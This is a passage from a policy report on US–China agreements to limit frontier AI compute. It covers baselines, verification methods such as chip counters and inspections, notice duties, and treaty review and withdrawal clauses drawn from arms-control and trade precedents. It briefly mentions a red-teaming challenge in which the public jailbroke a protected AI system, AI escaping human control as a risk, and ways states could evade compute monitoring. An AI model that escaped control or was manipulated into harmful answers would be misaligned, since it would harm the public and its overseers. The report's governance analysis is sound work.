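The table applies three rules to Epoch's 2025 figures and gives capacity as a percentage of the total Epoch tracked that year. The middle rule cuts each country's capacity by a third.

| Rule | United States | China | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at existing levels | 75 | 15 | 60 |
| Both cut by a third | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Common ceiling of 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

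Each rule treats the two countries equally in some sense. The first requires neither to give anything up, the second requires both to cut by the same percentage, and the third gives both the same right. Washington would prefer the first, as the Warsaw Pact preferred equal cuts when it had more troops. Beijing would prefer the third, which would make the United States give up almost half its capacity and let China more than double its own.

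The choice of unit has a similar effect. China's best models are close behind those of the United States, so it can ask for equal treatment if models are the measure. But it has only a fifth of the chips that the United States has, which American negotiators could use to justify an unequal limit. The two sides would therefore dispute the unit even if they trusted each other's figures.

The leader could offer the follower something in return for accepting an unequal baseline, as happened in Washington in 1922 with the promise on Pacific fortifications. For AI, the most obvious offer is access to American chips, but selling China more chips would change the quantities the treaty was supposed to fix. Shared safety research or tariff relief would avoid that problem. Negotiators could also let China grow to a lower ceiling by an agreed date. Both sides could then claim something, but each would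 have to trust the other to keep the deal once the gap had narrowed.

### Methods for checking a limit

Ansari used published studies rather than new tests to rate 20 hardware-based methods, some of which would have to be built into chips. He found that the methods most useful for a treaty are the least developed. The table combines his ratings with estimates from Baker and colleagues and from Scher and Thiergart.

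| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | How many chips a site holds | Usable now | The host must let inspectors in |
| Satellite images and power use | The size of a large site | Usable now | Cannot show what the chips are computing |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Secret or misreported projects | Need little preparation | Depend on staff who are willing to talk |
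| Timed signals between chips and known servers | Roughly where a chip is | Near term | A thief could copy the chip's secret key |
| Re-running parts of declared training | Whether a developer's records are true | Needs research | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Counters built into chips | How many calculations a chip has done | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 years to spread | Older chips lack secure counters |
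| Approval keys held by several governments | Whether all of them allowed a run | Speculative | Nobody has built a prototype |

The timed signals work because nothing travels faster than light. A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within a few thousandths of a second cannot be in Shanghai. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system could run on several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

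Inspectors could check how developers use their chips by comparing each site's records with the total chip-hours available. If the declared work accounts for nearly all of them, too few remain for a secret training run. Scher and Thiergart also describe a physical restriction. Engineers would connect chips closely within small groups but allow very little data to pass between groups. The chips could still answer users' questions, because text requires little data, but they could not efficiently share the much larger amounts needed for a big training run.

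Software can already recognise AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that it was right 95% of the time in one set of tests, but those tests took place under cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

Simpler checks could start earlier. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests asking buyers at short notice to return randomly chosen chips. A buyer who had secretly passed them on would struggle to comply. It also proposes video tours of data centres in which an auditor directs the camera. These methods are meant to catch export violations, but they could also help monitor an international agreement.

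Most of these plans still depend on on-site access. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying an AI agreement, and seven of them include on-site inspectors. China is unlikely to accept inspectors soon. Baker and colleagues think interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work could give some assurance with relatively little preparation. They think states could probably get around the chip-based methods until researchers improve them. An early limit would therefore have to be coarse, such as a ceiling on the number of very large data centres, which outsiders can already see.

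### Agreements that need no baseline

While delegates in Vienna argued about troop numbers, many of the same governments reached useful agreements elsewhere that did not require them to accept each other's estimates of their total forces. At Helsinki in 1975, they agreed to announce military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days in advance. At Stockholm in 1986, they extended the notice to 42 days, lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and gained the right to carry out inspections that the host could not refuse.

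A duty to give notice needs a trigger but no baseline, because the same trigger applies to both sides whatever they already own. A badly chosen trigger also does less harm than a badly chosen limit. If a compute threshold for notices falls out of date, governments get too few notices or too many, and they can correct it at the next review. By then, an outdated ceiling may already have let one side gain an advantage that it will not give back.

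For frontier AI, governments could require a brief notice before any training run above an agreed size. They could also require one before a company starts using a markedly stronger model in its own research, which would cover developers who improve their models without larger runs. Other duties would need no threshold, such as requiring developers to keep records of safety tests for a fixed period, test models before release, report incidents, and name a person who can answer a foreign government's questions.

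None of these duties would stop a developer from training a dangerous system, because it could announce a training run, complete it on schedule and comply fully. Governments that need to restrain developers would still have to agree on a unit of measurement and a baseline.

Governments could make that later negotiation easier by agreeing now to report chip capacity in H100-equivalents and training runs in FLOP in their notices, using the same counting rules and keeping the figures confidential. After several years they would have a series of numbers to compare with satellite images and chip sales. The Vienna negotiators had no such series when the Warsaw Pact produced its troop figures in 1976, almost three years after the talks began.

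## How can a partial agreement be reviewed, extended or ended?

A trigger for notices that works in 2027 may be outdated by 2029, and either government may want to leave if the other stops reporting. How easily the governments can change or leave the agreement depends on a few clauses negotiators write at the start.

A fixed term ends a treaty on a set date unless the parties renew it. A review clause requires them to meet and examine how the treaty is working, but not to change it. Automatic expiry ends the treaty if a specified event, such as a second agreement, has not happened by a deadline. Simplified amendment lets the parties change certain parts without ratifying the treaty again. A withdrawal clause lets one party leave, usually after giving notice.

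### Why states agree to a limited term

Governments often can't tell how a treaty will divide its benefits once circumstances change. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argued in *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001) that this uncertainty leads states to choose a limited term followed by renegotiation. They learn during the first term who gains, and can then adjust the agreement. Her main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. West Germany and Italy resisted a permanent treaty because they would be giving up nuclear weapons without knowing how much this would eventually disadvantage them. The negotiators settled on 25 years, after which a conference would decide whether to extend the treaty. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

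Suppose a deal brings two states gains of 10 a year each. After five years, new technology will tilt it so that one state gains 24 a year and the other loses 4, but neither knows in advance which it will be. The average is still 10, but the loser will want to cheat or leave, and a cautious government may refuse to sign at all. If the deal ends after five years, the two states can negotiate a new one that divides the same total of 20 evenly. If the new talks reduce each state's gain by the equivalent of 1 a year, each can expect a steady 9 instead of a gamble between 24 and −4. A short term is worth this reduction only if the uncertainty is large.

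A short-term agreement depends on the second negotiation succeeding. If technology has favoured one state in the meantime, that state will agree to share the benefits only if it would do badly without a deal. An advance in frontier AI that tilted the deal towards one state would probably also improve that state's position without a deal, so it might not agree to return to an even split. A short term would still make the first negotiation easier, as Fearon's model implies.

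### Montreal: tighter limits without a new treaty

Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on a chemical the treaty already covers without new approval from their parliaments. The secretariat must send members any proposal at least six months before they meet to decide on it. Members must seek consensus, but can decide by a two-thirds vote as a last resort. The clause reproduced in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* makes the decision binding on every member, including those that opposed it, and normally brings it into effect six months after the official notice.

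Members first used this procedure in London in June 1990, when they turned the planned halving of CFCs into a phase-out by 2000. The *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) took effect in March 1991. At the same meeting, members added new chemicals to the treaty, which required an ordinary amendment. The amendment did not take effect until August 1992, and it applied only to the states that had ratified it.

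An adjustment can be very small. In 1995 members lowered a cap on HCFCs, the chemicals that had replaced some CFCs, by changing one percentage in the formula from 3.1 to 2.8 (*Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*).

Governments accepted this procedure partly because the voting rule protected the main groups. Originally, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. The London amendment, published by UNEP, replaced that condition with separate majorities of developing countries and of all other members, so neither group can outvote the other.

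An AI agreement could use the same method to keep a compute threshold up to date as algorithms improve. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would let governments change its thresholds after it takes effect. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the treaty, because changes are quicker when fewer parties have to approve them. Neither country is likely to accept being outvoted, so each would need a veto over adjustments. The two countries would still have to agree on each change, but they wouldn't need a new ratification.

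### Fisheries: a partial deal with a deadline

Under the WTO's *Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies* (2022), members risk losing a partial deal if they don't finish it, which is meant to push them to do so. They began negotiating on fishing subsidies in the Doha Round in 2001. The agreement bans subsidies for illegal fishing, for fishing overfished stocks and for fishing on parts of the high seas that no regional body manages. Members postponed the hardest issue, how to limit subsidies that help fleets grow too large and catch too much.

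Under Article 12, the WTO's fisheries subsidies agreement "shall stand immediately terminated" if members do not adopt "comprehensive disciplines" within four years of its taking effect. The General Council, which runs the WTO between ministerial meetings, can decide otherwise. The agreement took effect on 15 September 2025, so the current deadline is 15 September 2029, as Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete, detailed* (2026) notes. The agreement's first full review need not take place until September 2030, a year after the agreement may have ended.

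Progress has been slow. At a ministerial conference in Cameroon in March 2026, governments promised to finish the second part by mid-2028. But Mongabay's *Talks to reduce funding for overfishing remain stalled at WTO meeting* (2026) quotes one observer who called the prospects "dim". Members spent the autumn exchanging ideas. The chair hopes to start work on a text early in 2027, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026).

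Officials and critics disagree about the deadline after which the existing deal would end automatically. In the WTO's *DDG Nordquist calls for urgent action on fisheries subsidies*, a deputy head of the organisation calls it a "smart commitment mechanism". Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO) likewise said in its *UK Statement for Trade Negotiations Committee* (2026) that the risk of losing the deal made the talks more urgent. But South Centre's *Reeling Towards Termination* (2025) describes the design as fragile and says that WTO law has no precedent for automatic termination of this kind.

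The threat works only on members that value the first agreement, and the governments that would lose most if it lapsed already want stricter rules. A state that would lose more from the fuller rules than it gains from the first agreement will prefer to have neither. Indonesia, the world's second-largest fishing nation, has not ratified the 2022 agreement and argues that the fuller rules would violate the law of the sea. It would lose little if the agreement lapsed. According to Trade β Blog, 42 members, a quarter of the total, have not ratified the agreement, and they account for almost 20% of the global sea catch.

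The General Council could extend the deadline, and members that expect an extension will feel less pressure. But the Council normally decides by consensus, so one member could block an extension that all the others wanted.

A similar deadline in an AI agreement could do more harm. If incident notices lapsed because the United States and China had failed to agree on training limits, both would lose a warning system, and the government that least wanted limits would have avoided them.

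### New START: an extension used up

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. Each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory, and they exchanged data on their forces twice a year. The treaty had an initial term of ten years from February 2011 and could be extended by up to five. The two governments extended it by the full five years in early 2021, shortly before it would have expired. It ended in February 2026 without a successor.

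Much of the treaty had stopped working by then. The two sides suspended inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, accusing the United States of violations, and Washington later withheld its own data in response. But both governments still had a legal ceiling on warheads, agreed rules for counting them, and inspection procedures they could have restarted without a new treaty. Since February 2026 they have had to negotiate all of these again, and a new treaty would need the US Senate's approval.

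In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's ceiling for another year if the United States did the same. Governments can make such promises quickly, as Washington and Moscow did when the SALT I freeze on missile launchers expired in 1977. But a promise about numbers gives neither side the right to inspect. If New START had allowed repeated short extensions, the governments could at least have kept its procedures available, although Russia might still have refused inspectors because of the war in Ukraine.

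### When would limits on AI no longer be needed?

Governments that limit frontier AI would also need a way to decide when they could safely relax the limit. In a July 2026 paper, Finke looked for precedents in eight cases: the 1991 treaty on strategic arms (START), the Washington Naval Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear ban treaty, the ABM Treaty on missile defences, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement and the two ozone treaties, which he counts as one.

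None of these treaties sets out how to tell when it has achieved its purpose and can end. They mostly set rules for states that want to leave early. Several allow a state to withdraw if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, and the state largely decides for itself whether they do. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, saying that it needed defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still don't recognise that withdrawal. The nuclear ban treaty is stricter, requiring 12 months' notice and keeping a state bound while it is at war.

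Finke assumes a treaty between China and the NATO countries that caps training compute. He judges each possible condition for relaxing the cap by four criteria, defined here from the most to the least weight he suggests giving them. Accuracy is how well the condition tracks a real fall in risk, even if companies try to manipulate it. Sovereignty is whether a state keeps a plausible way out if its view of AI changes. Verifiability is whether all members can tell that the condition has been met. The last criterion is precedent in earlier treaties.

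| Option | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for relaxing the limit | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed end date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| A period without AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
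| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be set later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

The ratings are Finke's own judgements. He rates progress on safety highest for accuracy, but nobody has agreed how much progress is enough. In one experiment he describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Governments that had relied on the first result would have relaxed the limit too soon.

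A period without incidents is easier to observe, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could deliberately cause an incident. A quiet period under a limit is also weak evidence about what would happen without one. With the global project, a state whose membership was required could keep the limit in force by refusing to join.

Finke therefore recommends setting the conditions later. The limit would apply for five years, during which members would set up a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Like the Vienna Convention on ozone, the plan leaves a hard decision for later, but its restrictions would start at once.

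The new organisation would give members time to learn, as Koremenos recommends. But if they could agree on neither an extension nor the conditions for relaxing the cap, it would apparently lapse, so a government could end it by refusing every proposal. The cap would also weaken as algorithms improved. If they became three times as efficient each year, an unchanged cap would after five years allow results that would have needed 243 times as much compute at the start. Members would therefore need a way to tighten the cap, such as the Montreal Protocol's adjustments, as well as conditions for relaxing it.

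### Four months' notice

Finke would let a member withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. He chose this period so that members could leave in time to stay ahead if a country outside the treaty, previously far behind, obtained enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and started building a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction time for a very large data centre, drawing a gigawatt of power, is 12 months, but developers have completed one frontier facility in about four. Four months' notice is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Koremenos and a co-author studied in 2010.

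The calculation assumes that construction will not get faster and that members can't predict or prevent an outsider's growth. It also assumes that the limit is roughly what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. If the limit were lower, an outsider could catch up by constructing a smaller building, which would take less time. If there were no serious outside competitor, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

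A state might still be able to withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. Under the general law of treaties, all the parties can agree to end a treaty, and a state can sometimes leave after a fundamental change that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks an outsider's sudden progress might qualify. But a government would struggle to call that progress unforeseen when experts were discussing it before the treaty existed.

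The larger problem is that the four-month notice period protects members from an outsider but not from each other. A member that leaves may already own the chips it needs to train a larger model, having used them to run existing ones. At the chip speeds Scher and colleagues use to set their limits, 100,000 Nvidia H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed ceiling, in about 12 days. If the United States gave notice, China would have four months and a few days before a much larger American model might exist. China would probably want a longer warning, while a member worried about an outsider would want a shorter one.

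### Easy exit and known end dates

A short notice period for withdrawal makes a treaty easier to sign, because a government that changes its mind can leave quickly. But it also makes members less willing to give up anything they couldn't rebuild within that period. Suppose that obeying a treaty means breaking up a research team that would take nine months to rebuild. If a rival could leave with four months' notice, the government could be without its team for five months after the rival left, so it might keep the team together on other work.

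A known end date weakens enforcement as it approaches. In the earlier example of shallow and deep agreements, a cheater had a year before its partner noticed, and the punishment then had to last from four months to a year for the deeper agreements to deter cheating. A party therefore gains by cheating in the last 16 months of a moderately deep agreement, or the last two years of the deepest one, because the treaty expires before the punishment has lasted long enough. Both sides can work this out, so each may cheat even earlier because it expects the other to. A good chance of renewal reduces the problem, because a cheater would then lose the next term as well.

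States can also prepare for a treaty's end without breaking any rule. The Washington Naval Treaty ran until the end of 1936 and would have continued if no country had given two years' notice to end it. Japan gave notice in December 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone. While it was still in force, Japanese engineers were designing the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice as heavy as the treaty allowed, and shipbuilders began work on it in 1937.

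Under a cap on training, a company could similarly buy chips, collect data and test new designs in small runs, then start a very large run the day after the cap expired. Finke suggests that members might have to restrict such preparations too, which would be harder to enforce. Raising the cap in steps would help, because a company that had stockpiled chips could not use them all at once. Incident notices don't have this problem, because a government gains nothing by saving up warnings.

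### A sample set of clauses

The table is illustrative, and no government has proposed it. It assumes an agreement among the United States, China and any other states that join, covering incident notices, exchanges of testing methods and advance notice of large training runs.

| Clause | Illustrative terms |
|---|---|
| Duration | Five years, then repeated two-year periods unless the United States or China objects at least a year before the current period ends |
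| Review | Technical staff check the triggers for notices every six months, and ministers review the whole agreement every two years |
| Adjustment | Parties may change the compute threshold for notices and the list of reportable incidents if the United States, China and a majority of the others approve; changes bind all parties after 60 days |
| Amendment | Any new duty, including a limit on training, needs ratification and binds only the states that ratify it |
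| Unfinished issues | Talks on how to check and limit training start within a year; existing duties continue if the talks fail |
| Withdrawal | Six months' notice with written reasons; all duties continue during that time |
| After the end | Former parties keep the incident channel open for another year and continue to protect confidential information |

With the clause on unfinished issues, the parties give up the pressure that the fisheries deadline was meant to create. A government satisfied with notices could let the talks on training drag on for years, but it could not use their failure to close the warning line. The notice period is six months rather than Finke's four because a state that is leaving loses little by sending warnings for two more months. If the parties later agreed to limit training, that limit would need its own notice period, based on how quickly each party could turn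 its existing chips to a large training run.
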